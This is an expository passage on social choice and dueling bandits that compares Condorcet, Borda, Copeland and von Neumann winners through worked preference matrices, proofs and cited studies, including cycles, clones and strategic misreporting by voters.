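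Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because the aim in many applications is to give users what they want. If users had to choose between options 1 and 2, more would choose option 1, regardless of how either option fares against option 3.

Option 3 also affects the Borda winner, even though it loses to both of the others. If we remove it, the Borda scores of options 1 and 2 become 0.51 and 0.49, and option 1 wins. Adding duplicates of a weak option can also change the Borda winner.

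Lahiri (2023), in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*, turns the objection to such influence into a theorem. It concerns rules that choose from a collection of rankings, which we can think of as one ranking per voter. Lahiri imposes two requirements:

- If the same two options fill the top two places in every ranking, the rule chooses the one that more voters rank first.
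- If the rule chooses x and not y, then it still doesn't choose y after voters change their rankings, as long as each voter keeps x and y in the same order.

Among collections of rankings that have a Condorcet winner, only the rule that always chooses it satisfies both requirements. Suppose a rule that satisfies both chooses y although x is the Condorcet winner. If we move x and y to the top of every ranking without changing their order relative to each other, the rule must choose x and not y, by the first requirement. When we return the other options to their original places, the rule still cannot choose y, by the second requirement, which contradicts the assumption.

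Someone who favours the Borda score will reject the second requirement because it forbids using other options as evidence about x and y. In Lahiri's example with six voters, x and y tie 3–3, and their results against a third option determine which of them is the only unbeaten option. So even Condorcet's rule breaks the requirement if we extend the rule to choose the unbeaten option in such cases.

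### The average-strength argument

Jamieson and colleagues think b should clearly win in their extreme case. They suggest imagining the options as T-shirt designs that users compare in pairs. Users are almost evenly split between c and every other design, including b, but they overwhelmingly prefer b to all the rest.

They add that the Borda winner is less sensitive to errors in estimating the matrix. For example, suppose we collect 100 comparisons for each pair in the three-option matrix. Option 1 beats both rivals in the data only about 29 per cent of the time. About 38 per cent of the time, option 2 wins most of its comparisons with option 1 and looks like the Condorcet winner. Option 2 has a higher estimated Borda score than option 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

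Finding the Condorcet winner would take a lot of data. The number of comparisons needed to establish which option wins a pair grows as one over the square of the gap, which is 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. For the Borda scores of options 1 and 2, the corresponding figure is one over 0.185 squared, or about 29. Saad and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes avoid testing the Condorcet winner's narrow wins by finding a clear defeat for each of the other options. This works for option 3, which loses heavily to option 2. But option 2 loses only to option 1, and narrowly, so the learner still has to test that pair.

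Akash and colleagues go further and claim, too generally, that the Borda score is the most robust benchmark for problems in which transitivity may fail. The Borda winner is easy to identify here because its lead is large, but many weak options can shrink a Borda lead to a small fraction of the direct gap, as the previous section showed. Difficulty in identifying a winner is also a poor reason to think it's the wrong one.

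### What a 51 per cent win can mean

Much depends on why option 1 wins only 51 per cent of the time. Suppose the matrix comes from 100 voters with fixed rankings:

- 41 rank the options 1, 2, 3;
- 10 rank them 1, 3, 2;
- 49 rank them 2, 3, 1.

These voters produce exactly the probabilities in the three-option matrix. Option 1 is the first choice of 51 voters and the last choice of the other 49, whereas only 10 voters put option 2 last. If moving up one place is worth the same to every voter, option 2 gives them the greater total benefit. Baharad and Nitzan (2010) write in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach* that rules that let a simple majority decide disregard the minority's preferences, and that the Borda rule reduces this problem but weakens the majority principle.

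This can also happen with a larger majority. In an example from Lahiri, three of five voters rank four options x, y, w, z, one ranks them z, y, w, x and one ranks them w, y, z, x. Option x beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2, but two voters rank it last, while all five rank y second. If the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, y wins the Borda count with 15 points to x's 14.

Suppose all the judges agree on how good the options are, but option 1 is so unlike the other two that judges can barely compare it with them. In the previous section's logistic model, which divides the score difference by the difficulty of the comparison, let options 1, 2 and 3 have scores 6.2, 2.2 and 0. Let the difficulty be 100 for options 1 and 2, 101 for options 1 and 3, and 1 for options 2 and 3. Option 1 then beats option 2 with probability 0.51 and option 3 with probability 0.515, while option 2 beats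 option 3 with probability 0.90. These probabilities are almost the same as in the earlier matrix, but here option 1 is much the best of the three. The Borda score favours option 2 only because judges can see its advantage over option 3 more easily than option 1's advantage over either.

In that model, the option with the highest score is always the Condorcet winner, since difficulty moves a win probability closer to 1/2 but never past it. The case for the Borda winner is therefore much stronger when narrow wins reflect divided opinion than when they reflect hard comparisons. We can't determine which explanation is right from the preference matrix alone. Repeating the same comparisons with the same people would help, because voters with fixed rankings would repeat their answers, while uncertain judges would often change theirs.

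### What a wrong choice costs

By the majority standard, the loss from choosing the Borda winner is the gap by which it loses to the Condorcet winner, which is 0.01 in the three-option matrix. By the average standard, the loss from choosing the Condorcet winner is the difference between the two Borda scores, which is 0.185 in the same matrix.

*Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the two costs are equal. Each option is a team that assigns one candidate to each of two positions. The paper compares two teams by averaging the win probabilities at the two positions. The first position has three candidates, X, Y and Z. X beats both Y and Z with probability 0.55, and Y always beats Z. The second position has two candidates, one of whom always beats the other. The weaker one is Z, who can't fill both positions, so there are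 five possible teams.

The best teams have the stronger candidate in the second position and either X or Y in the first. The team with X beats every other team and is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.615. The team with Y has the highest Borda score, 0.64. (Both averages include a team's comparison with itself.) X's team beats Y's with probability 0.525, so Y's team is 0.025 short of an even chance against X's, while X's team is 0.025 short of the highest Borda score. The conflict comes entirely from the first position, where X, Y and Z have the same pattern of results as options 1, 2 and 3.

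Choosing the Borda winner can also mean a larger loss in the head-to-head comparison than choosing the Condorcet winner means in Borda score. Suppose there are five options, and the Condorcet winner c always beats b but beats each of the other three with probability only 0.51, while b always beats those three. The Borda scores are 0.633 for c and 0.75 for b, so b is the Borda winner even though it always loses to c.

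| | gap by which the Borda winner loses to the Condorcet winner | Borda winner's lead in Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| three-option matrix | 0.01 | 0.185 |
| candidates and positions | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| five options | 0.5 | 0.118 |

The five-option matrix has a consistent order, but it is only weakly transitive. Moderate transitivity rules out such a heavy defeat for the Borda winner. If b does better than c against some opponent k, moderate transitivity requires p(c,k) to be at least p(c,b), so each opponent can add at most 1/2 − d(c,b) to b's side of the K-option inequality. For b to outscore c, 2d(c,b) must be less than (K − 2)(1/2 − d(c,b)), so p(c,b) must be below (K − 1)/K. With five options, the Borda winner must therefore win more than a fifth of its comparisons with the Condorcet winner.

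Whether option 1 or option 2 is the better choice depends on how the chosen option will be used. If users will only choose between these two, option 2's Borda lead of 0.185 is irrelevant, and 51 per cent of them will prefer option 1. If the chosen option will replace option 3, which is already in use, option 2 is far better, since it beats option 3 with probability 0.90, compared with 0.51 for option 1. The Borda score is directly relevant when the chosen option will face every other option equally often, as in a round-robin tournament. Otherwise, using it assumes that strength against the whole field is a sign of quality.

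The philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* that Borda's defenders have no argument that should change the minds of people who accept majority decision, and that Condorcet's defenders can't refute Borda either. That seems right about the general principles, but in a particular application, knowing why the narrow wins are narrow and what the chosen option will be compared with can give a good reason to prefer one method over the other.

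### An algorithm that can settle on the Borda winner

An algorithm designed to find the Condorcet winner can end up with the Borda winner by mistake. Yue and Joachims's algorithm, Beat the Mean, is an example. It works as follows:

- It keeps a set of active options and repeatedly compares each one with an opponent drawn at random from that set.
- It records each option's average win rate, with a margin of error called the confidence radius.
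- When the highest and lowest averages differ by at least twice the radius, it removes the option with the lowest average and discards all comparisons with that option.
- It continues until one option remains or it runs out of comparisons, and then returns the option with the highest average.

These averages estimate Borda scores within the active set, so the Condorcet winner may not have the highest one, as Yue and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote. Their method only has to keep the Condorcet winner in the active set, which requires a wide enough radius. They make the radius proportional to γ², where γ is the measure of transitivity violations from the previous section. The user has to supply γ in advance.

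Zoghi and colleagues warn that if the user sets γ too low, the algorithm can choose the Borda winner with high probability. The extreme case with 100 options shows how. Suppose that the 98 options other than b and c tie with one another. Counting self-comparisons, the expected averages are 0.99 for b, 0.51 for c and 0.495 for each of the others. This matrix needs a γ of 50. If the user sets γ to 1 and uses the narrower radius that Yue and Joachims recommend for that value, b's lead is large enough to trigger a removal after a few hundred comparisons per option. The sampling error in each average is then about 0.03, twice c's expected lead over the 98, so the choice of which option to remove depends in large part on chance. The algorithm may remove c in this round or a later one, which leaves b as the option that beats all the others remaining.

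The three-option matrix carries less of this risk. Option 3 has by far the lowest average, so it will almost certainly be removed first, and options 1 and 2 are then compared directly. But the correct γ for this matrix is 40, since 40 times the gap of 0.01 equals the gap of 0.40 between options 2 and 3. The radius is therefore 1,600 times wider than at γ = 1, and shrinking it to a given size takes about 2.6 million times as many comparisons. If the comparisons run out before the first removal, the algorithm returns the option with the highest average, most likely option 2.

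## A three-option cycle with unequal margins

When preferences among three options form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner. In the next matrix, A beats B by a wide margin, B narrowly beats C, and C narrowly beats A.

| | against A | against B | against C | options beaten | Borda score | von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.65 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 | 1/6 |
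| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2/3 |

Each option beats one rival, so all three are Copeland winners. Borda picks A because of its big win over B. The von Neumann winner gives some probability to every option but gives the most to C, which beats A. Every option in this mixture is therefore a Copeland winner, although in larger matrices the mixture may include no Copeland winners.

Three-option cycles also matter in larger matrices. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that every longer cycle contains a three-option cycle if no two options tie. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning shortens longer cycles one option at a time.

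### Deriving the weights

Write a for the margin of A over B, b for the margin of B over C, and c for the margin of C over A. All three are positive. A von Neumann winner w must satisfy

- against A: c·w(C) ≥ a·w(B)
- against B: a·w(A) ≥ b·w(C)
- against C: b·w(B) ≥ c·w(A)

Applying the first line, then the third, then the second gives

w(C) ≥ (a/c)·w(B) ≥ (a/b)·w(A) ≥ w(C).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it is an equality. The weights must add up to 1, which leaves only one solution:

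w(A) = b/(a + b + c), w(B) = c/(a + b + c), w(C) = a/(a + b + c).

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. Here the margins are a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and c = 0.2, so the weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The mixture ties with every option:

- against A: 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 1/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5
- against C: 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

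If the three margins are equal, the options are symmetric, so the formula gives each a weight of 1/3. Borda and Copeland also tie them. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each, all three Borda scores are 0.5.

### Why A's large win helps C

The mixture has to avoid losing to either A or B. Against B, each draw of A gains a margin of 0.8 and each draw of C loses 0.2, so one draw of A offsets four draws of C. Against A, each draw of B loses 0.8 and each draw of C gains 0.2, so it takes four draws of C to offset one draw of B. More weight on A would make the mixture lose to C unless B's weight also rose, and more weight on B would make the mixture do worse against A.

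If A's probability of beating B rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the other results stay at 0.6, A's Borda score goes up from 0.5 to 0.65, but its von Neumann weight falls from 1/3 to 1/6. C's weight doubles, although none of C's own results have changed. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen use three-option cycles to show that the method is not monotonic, meaning that an option's chance of winning can fall when a voter ranks it higher. The ratio of A's weight to B's stays the same, because it is b to c, which doesn't depend on the margin between A and B.

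The same formula appears in ecology. West, Mobilia and Rucklidge (2017), in *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, describe three species, of which A preys on B, B on C and C on A. The species can coexist in constant proportions only if each one's share is proportional to the predation rate between the other two. When A kills B faster, C benefits because B is its only predator. (From other starting points, a very large population circles around these proportions without settling there.)

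C's weight also depends on A being available. If B and C were the only options, B would win outright and C would have no weight. Adding A raises C's weight from 0 to 2/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives the symmetric version, in which a third option closes the cycle and raises a beaten option's weight from 0 to 1/3. The previous section's complaint about Borda was that a third option can change the result between two others, and a similar complaint applies to the von Neumann winner. But under Borda, the third option can do this even if it loses to both. A von Neumann winner remains one when an option it gives no weight is removed.

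### Worst case and average

The next table compares the three options with two mixtures. The average column is the Borda score, which for a mixture is the weighted average of its options' scores.

| choice | against A | against B | against C | worst case | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
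| equal mixture | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| von Neumann winner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

No choice can guarantee a win rate above 0.5. The von Neumann winner guarantees 0.5, but its average win rate is 0.15 lower than A's. The mixture wins half the time against any option, while A does better as long as C turns up less than four times as often as B. A is therefore the better choice for someone who expects all three options to turn up about equally often, and the mixture is better against an opponent who knows the choice and can respond to it.

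Randomising alone doesn't help, since the equal mixture of the three options has the same worst case as A. Replacing every margin with its sign, as Kreweras did, produces this equal mixture. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker compare the versions that Fishburn's definition allows in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. They prove that only the version based on the margins themselves is always efficient, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for some.

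### How consistent judges produce a cycle

The voters' cycle in the first section is the standard example of the Condorcet paradox. Three equal groups of voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each group rejects a different one of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", and accepts the other two. Two thirds of the voters therefore accept each statement, though no voter accepts all three.

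The groups don't have to be equal in size. Only the second group prefers B to A, so p(A,B) is 1 minus that group's share. In the same way, p(B,C) is 1 minus the third group's share and p(C,A) is 1 minus the first's. These three rankings produce a cycle whenever every group contains less than half the voters. Liu and colleagues also considered populations divided at random among all six possible rankings of three options, and about 6 per cent of these populations had a cycle.

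However, consistent judges could not have produced the matrix with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, because those probabilities add up to 2.1 and the limit for any mixture of rankings is 2. At least a tenth of the judges would have to give cyclic answers themselves, perhaps because they look at different qualities in different pairs. The matrix would come out exactly if 40 per cent of the judges ranked the options A, B, C, another 40 per cent C, A, B, and 10 per cent B, C, A, with the remaining 10 per cent answering in a cycle.

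A small change brings it within the limit. An example from Brandl and colleagues, with the options relabelled, has five voters. Two rank the options A > B > C, two rank them C > A > B, and one ranks them B > C > A. A beats B with probability 0.8, while B still beats C and C still beats A, each with probability 0.6. Borda still picks A, with a score of 0.6, and the von Neumann weights on A, B and C are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5.

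Voters in this example can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one of the two voters who rank the options A, B, C reports B, A, C instead. A's win over B shrinks to 0.6 and every weight becomes 1/3. This raises the chance of the voter's favourite, A, from 1/5 to 1/3 and cuts the chance of their last choice, C, from 3/5 to 1/3. Brandl and colleagues prove that someone can always manipulate the margin-based lottery if every option loses to another and every possible ranking has at least one voter. When there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can make an outcome they prefer more likely than one they like less.

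### The objection to randomising

A critic could say that a lottery only hides an arbitrary choice, since chance still decides which option wins. Rivest and Shen quote a related objection from the economist Roger Myerson, who cites the political scientist William Riker. The objection is that a result that depends on a random draw can't be a pure expression of the voters' will, because the draw is unrelated to their preferences.

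Rivest and Shen reply that any fixed choice is open to a worse complaint. If a rule picks A, 60 per cent of judges would rather have C. If it picks C, 60 per cent would rather have B, and if it picks B, 90 per cent would rather have A. Everyone can see in advance which alternative the majority prefers to each fixed choice, but there is no such alternative to the mixture.

This answers the objection only before the draw. Once an option has won, a majority still prefers another one to it. The lottery's advantage also depends on an opponent who can exploit a predictable choice. Rivest and Shen tested a deterministic version of their method, which always picks the option with the largest weight (C in this matrix). They simulated 10,000 elections, each with five candidates and 100 voters. On average, the share of voters who preferred the deterministic version's choice to Borda's exceeded the share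 who preferred Borda's by 0.53 percentage points. For the lottery, the figure was 0.25 points. Borda doesn't adapt to its rival, so randomising brought no benefit.

The margins determine the weights. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* describes a way to reach them without calculating anything. Someone fills an urn with many balls, each labelled with an option. They repeatedly draw two balls, ask a random voter which option is better, and put both balls back with the winner's label. Occasionally, they give a random ball a random label, so that no option disappears for good. If this random relabelling is rare and the urn is large enough, the proportions of the labels stay close to the von Neumann weights most of the time. With the probabilities in this matrix, about two thirds of the balls would be labelled C.

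A stronger reason to call the lottery arbitrary is that its weights can change abruptly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in the mix of judges can change the weights a lot. If C beats A with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, C's weight is 0.78. If that probability falls to 0.49, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's weight drops to zero. But the guarantee changes much less than the weights. After the fall to 0.49, the old mixture would still win at least 48.4 per cent of comparisons with any option.

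People accept chance to settle exact ties. Rivest and Shen mention a 2009 city council race in Cave Creek, Arizona, in which two tied candidates drew cards from a shuffled deck. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Condorcet regarded cycles as ties too. Comparing a cycle to a tie is convincing when the cycle is symmetric, because nothing distinguishes the options. The comparison is weaker when the margins differ, because a supporter of A can point to its higher average and a supporter of C can point to its win over A.

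*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* accepts that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, and that risk-averse voters may prefer a sure outcome when a decision is made only once. Randomising is easier to justify when a group chooses often, such as colleagues deciding where to have lunch each day, or when a language model samples a new answer each time. The weights can also be shares of a budget or of time, so no draw is needed. For example, the colleagues could go to C on four days out of six, and to A and B on one day each.

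## A five-option matrix in which the von Neumann winner excludes the Copeland winner

In a three-option cycle, every option is a Copeland winner and gets some von Neumann weight. With five options, an option can beat more rivals than any other does and still get no weight. Dudík and colleagues give an example in an appendix. The entries in the next matrix are margins, so 0.5 means a win probability of 0.75, 0.2 means 0.6, and −0.95 means 0.025.

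| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | options beaten | Borda score | von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 2 | 0.455 | 1/3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.530 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.530 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.445 | 0 |

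Option 4 beats options 2, 3 and 5, which makes it the only Copeland winner. It is also the Borda winner. The Borda scores include self-comparisons, so each is 1/2 plus a tenth of the row's sum. Row 4 sums to 0.4, while rows 2 and 3 sum to 0.3 each.

Dudík and colleagues also try a method based on a random walk. The walk is more likely to move from the current option to another if the other has a higher chance of beating it. It spends 21.7 per cent of its time at option 4, more than at any other option.

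The von Neumann winner is the equal mixture of options 1, 2 and 3. Its expected margins are:

- against 1: (0 − 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0
- against 2: (0.5 + 0 − 0.5)/3 = 0
- against 3: (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0
- against 4: (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.033
- against 5: (−0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.017

This mixture is the only von Neumann winner. It ties with options 1, 2 and 3 and beats options 4 and 5, so it beats any distribution that includes option 4 or 5. Any von Neumann winner must therefore use only options 1, 2 and 3, and it must weight them equally because they form a cycle with equal margins.

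Consistent judges could not have produced these exact numbers, because the three win probabilities in the cycle add up to 2.25, above the limit of 2. But multiplying every margin by the same positive number changes none of the winners, and voters with fixed rankings can produce a scaled-down version. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, describe David McGarvey's 1953 construction, which uses pairs of voters. One voter ranks i first, j second and the other options below them in some order. The second ranks the other options in the reverse order, then i, then j. Together they put i ahead of j by two votes and leave every other pair of options tied. Combining 97 such pairs of voters gives 194 voters whose majority margins are exactly proportional to those in this matrix.

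### Why the option with the most wins gets no weight

Option 4 beats options 2 and 3 by only 0.2 each and loses to option 1 by 0.5. Against the mixture, the two gains don't make up for the loss. Option 4's one big win is over option 5, which the mixture never draws. The Copeland score ignores the size of margins, so all three wins count equally and the heavy defeat counts as a single loss.

Option 1 is the only option that beats option 4, which would otherwise be the Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner gives option 1 a probability of about one third because a mixture of options 2 and 3 alone would lose to option 4. A critic could fairly question this, since option 1 has the second-lowest Borda score and loses to option 5 with probability 0.975.

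Suppose option 4 beat options 2 and 3 more often, with everything else unchanged. The mixture stops beating option 4 when option 4's win probability against each of them reaches 0.625, because its two narrow margins then add up to 0.5. Just above that point the weights jump, as they can in a three-option cycle. At 0.63 the von Neumann winner puts about 40 per cent of its weight on each of options 3 and 4, 21 per cent on option 1, and none on option 2. The old mixture would still win 49.7 per cent of its comparisons with option 4.

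### What each choice gives up

The next table shows win probabilities. The averages include all five opponents, so option 4's average includes a comparison with itself.

| choice | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | worst case | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| option 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.540 |
| mixture of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.508 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

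Compared with the mixture, option 4 wins 3.5 percentage points more often against a uniform opponent but 25 points less often against option 1. If the other four options are equally common, option 4 does better than the mixture as long as option 1 makes up less than about 30 per cent of opponents. Against option 4 itself, the mixture wins 51.7 per cent of the time, close to a tie.

Option 4's higher average comes entirely from its wins over option 5. If we remove option 5, option 4's average falls to 0.488, below the mixture's 0.504, and option 1 becomes the Borda winner. Options 1 and 4 then tie for the Copeland win with two victories each, while the von Neumann winner stays the same. The case for option 4 therefore depends on why option 5 is in the comparison. Beating option 5 75 per cent of the time is valuable if it is a serious alternative that users will often meet, but it's hard to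 see why an option added only to fill out the list should decide the result.

### Keeping only who beats whom

The equilibrium changes if every margin is replaced with its sign, so that each win counts as 1 and each defeat as −1. Option 4's two narrow wins then outweigh its one heavy defeat, so the equal mixture of options 1, 2 and 3 loses to it. The new equilibrium is the equal mixture of options 1, 3 and 4. These three form a cycle (1 beats 4, 4 beats 3 and 3 beats 1), so the mixture ties with each of them. Options 2 and 5 each lose to two of the three, so the mixture has an expected payoff of 1/3 against each.

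The Copeland winner therefore enters and option 2 drops out. Option 4 beats option 2 and both of the options that option 2 beats, so once margins no longer count, option 2 has no advantage over option 4. When margins count, option 2 has the advantage of beating option 3 with probability 0.75, compared with only 0.6 for option 4.

The two equilibria suit different purposes. The one based on signs guarantees that the option drawn is at least as likely to have a majority over the opponent as to face a majority against it. That would suit a political party that wants to win an election and doesn't care by how much. But if one randomly chosen judge decides the result, the size of each majority matters. Under the actual probabilities, the sign-based mixture of options 1, 3 and 4 wins only 45 per cent of the time against option 3.

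### Which winners use the margins

In 1977 Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need. *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) explains that the first class uses only the majority result for each pair, while the second also uses the size of the majorities. The Condorcet and Copeland winners belong to the first class, and the Borda and von Neumann winners belong to the second. If there is a Condorcet winner, however, the von Neumann winner depends only on the majority results.

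| winner | information used | original matrix | after erasing margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | majorities | none | none |
| Copeland | majorities | 4 | 4 |
| Borda | margins | 4 | 4 |
| von Neumann | margins | mixture of 1, 2 and 3 | mixture of 1, 3 and 4 |

If we ignore the margins and record only which option wins each pair, each row sum is the option's wins minus its losses. When there are no ties, this puts the options in the same order as their number of wins, so the Borda and Copeland scores must agree.

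Varying one number in the original matrix shows how the rules differ. Let q be the probability that option 4 beats option 2, which is also the probability that it beats option 3.

- Option 4 is the Copeland winner when q is above 0.5.
- It is the Borda winner when q is above 0.583.
- It gets von Neumann weight when q is above 0.625.

Dudík and colleagues set q at 0.6, between the second and third thresholds. If q were 0.55, option 4 would win only under Copeland, and options 2 and 3 would tie for the Borda win. If q fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the Copeland winner would change from option 4 to a tie between options 2 and 3, but the von Neumann winner would not change.

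Using only majorities doesn't necessarily save effort. Dey (2018) proves in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that any method of finding all the Copeland winners must, in the worst case, check who wins every pair. For the equilibrium based on signs, the number of pairs to check also grows with the square of the number of options.

### What is proved about the majority-only equilibrium

Social choice theorists call a record of who beats whom, with no ties, a tournament. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) and, independently, Fisher and Ryan (1995) proved that the equilibrium based on signs is unique in every tournament (recounted in Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023, *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*). The support of this equilibrium is the bipartisan set, which is {1, 3, 4} in the five-option example.

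Two larger sets limit where the winners can be. The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. The uncovered set is stricter and contains the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) gives an equivalent test. An option is uncovered if and only if, for every other option, it beats that option or beats something that beats it.

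In the five-option matrix, the top cycle contains all five options. Option 4 covers option 2, and option 3 covers option 5, which leaves options 1, 3 and 4 uncovered.

A Copeland winner is always uncovered, because an option that covered it would have at least one more win. The bipartisan set is also always inside the uncovered set, which is inside the top cycle. The von Neumann winner, which uses margins, can give weight to options outside the uncovered set, but De Donder and colleagues prove that its support is always within the top cycle. A von Neumann winner for the top cycle alone beats or ties every option inside the top cycle and beats every option outside. It would therefore beat any distribution that gave weight to an outside option, so no such distribution can be a von Neumann winner.

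The von Neumann winner can still include covered options, as it does with option 2. For margins, De Donder and colleagues use a weighted version of covering that compares how well the two options do against each opponent. Option 4 covers option 2 by majorities but not in the weighted sense, because option 2 does better against option 3 than option 4 does. Both the Borda winner and the support of the von Neumann winner always lie in the weighted uncovered set. Only Borda can choose an option outside the top cycle, as it does whenever it rejects a Condorcet winner.

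A Copeland winner need not belong to the bipartisan set, although both lie in the uncovered set. Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, used a computer to search every tournament of up to ten options, about ten million in all, and found that the smallest tournaments in which no Copeland winner belongs to the bipartisan set have eight options. The next table gives an example.

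| option | beats | number of wins | equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d, e | 4 | 1/3 |
| b | c, d, e, g, h | 5 | 0 |
| c | d, f, g, h | 4 | 1/9 |
| d | e, f, g, h | 4 | 1/9 |
| e | c, f, g, h | 4 | 1/9 |
| f | a, b, g, h | 4 | 1/3 |
| g | a, h | 2 | 0 |
| h | a | 1 | 0 |

Options c, d and e form a small cycle and have the same results against every other option. They therefore act as one option in a larger cycle, where a beats them, they beat f, and f beats a. The von Neumann winner gives each of these three positions a weight of 1/3, so c, d and e together get 1/3. Option b beats c, d and e but loses to a and f, which together hold 2/3 of the weight. It still has the highest Copeland score because its wins over c, d and e count as three, and it gets two more for beating g and h, which have no weight.

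Six options are enough if several can tie as Copeland winners and only one of them has to be outside the von Neumann winner's support. Suppose x, y and z form a cycle, and three added options each beat a different one of them and lose to the other two. If one of the added options also beats the other two added options, it has three wins, the same number as x, y and z each have. The equilibrium still puts all its weight on x, y and z.

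When the matrix records margins and no two options tie, the von Neumann winner can exclude every Copeland winner with five options but not with four. If there is no Condorcet winner, the support of the von Neumann winner must contain a three-option cycle, since otherwise one option in the support would beat all the others in it and therefore beat the mixture. With four options, every such cycle contains a Copeland winner. Either three options form a cycle and all beat the fourth, so the Copeland winners are the members of the cycle, or there are two three-option cycles and one Copeland winner belongs to both.

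Erasing the margins in the five-option matrix leaves two of the three options in the equilibrium's support. In other matrices, the supports with and without margins may have no option in common, according to a 1994 result by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton that De Donder and colleagues cite.

Such conflicts can occur only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is uncommon in real preference data. Seedig examined 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and all but nine had a Condorcet winner. In more than 99.9 per cent of the search-ranker matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner.

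## Duplicate options that change the winner

A copy of an option adds no information about which option is best, but it can change the Borda and Copeland winners. In the next matrix, option 1 beats both others, and option 3 is the worst.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Borda score | Borda score after cloning 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
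| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.317 |

Option 1 wins under all four definitions. Suppose someone adds a clone of option 3 that ties with option 3 and has the same win rates against options 1 and 2. Option 2 then has the highest Borda score, because its win rate against option 3 is 0.15 higher than option 1's and that advantage now counts twice. Option 1 still beats every other option, including the clone, so it remains the Condorcet winner and the only Copeland and von Neumann winner.

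Anyone who can add options can exploit this. More copies of option 3 would widen option 2's lead, while a copy of option 1 or option 2 would help option 1. Khalaf and colleagues point out that developers can easily crowd a leaderboard by releasing several close variants of a language model.

### The Borda winner depends on the opponents

Cloning changes the Borda winner because it changes the opponent distribution. Let q be that distribution, and count an option's comparison with itself as 1/2. Option 1's score then exceeds option 2's by

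0.1 q(1) + 0.1 q(2) − 0.15 q(3) = 0.1 − 0.25 q(3).

Option 1 therefore wins if option 3 makes up less than 40 per cent of opponents, and option 2 wins if option 3 makes up more. Option 3 makes up 33 per cent of the original list, and option 3 and its clone together make up 50 per cent of the new one, so adding the clone changes the winner from option 1 to option 2.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the Borda score relative to the distribution that supplies the comparisons. A preference matrix therefore doesn't determine a Borda winner until that distribution is specified. The usual definition gives equal weight to every entry in the list of options.

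Whether the clone distorts the result depends on why it is there. Counting option 3 twice makes the Borda score more relevant if option 3 will be the alternative half the time. But if it appears twice because two people happened to submit it, the change of winner is an accident.

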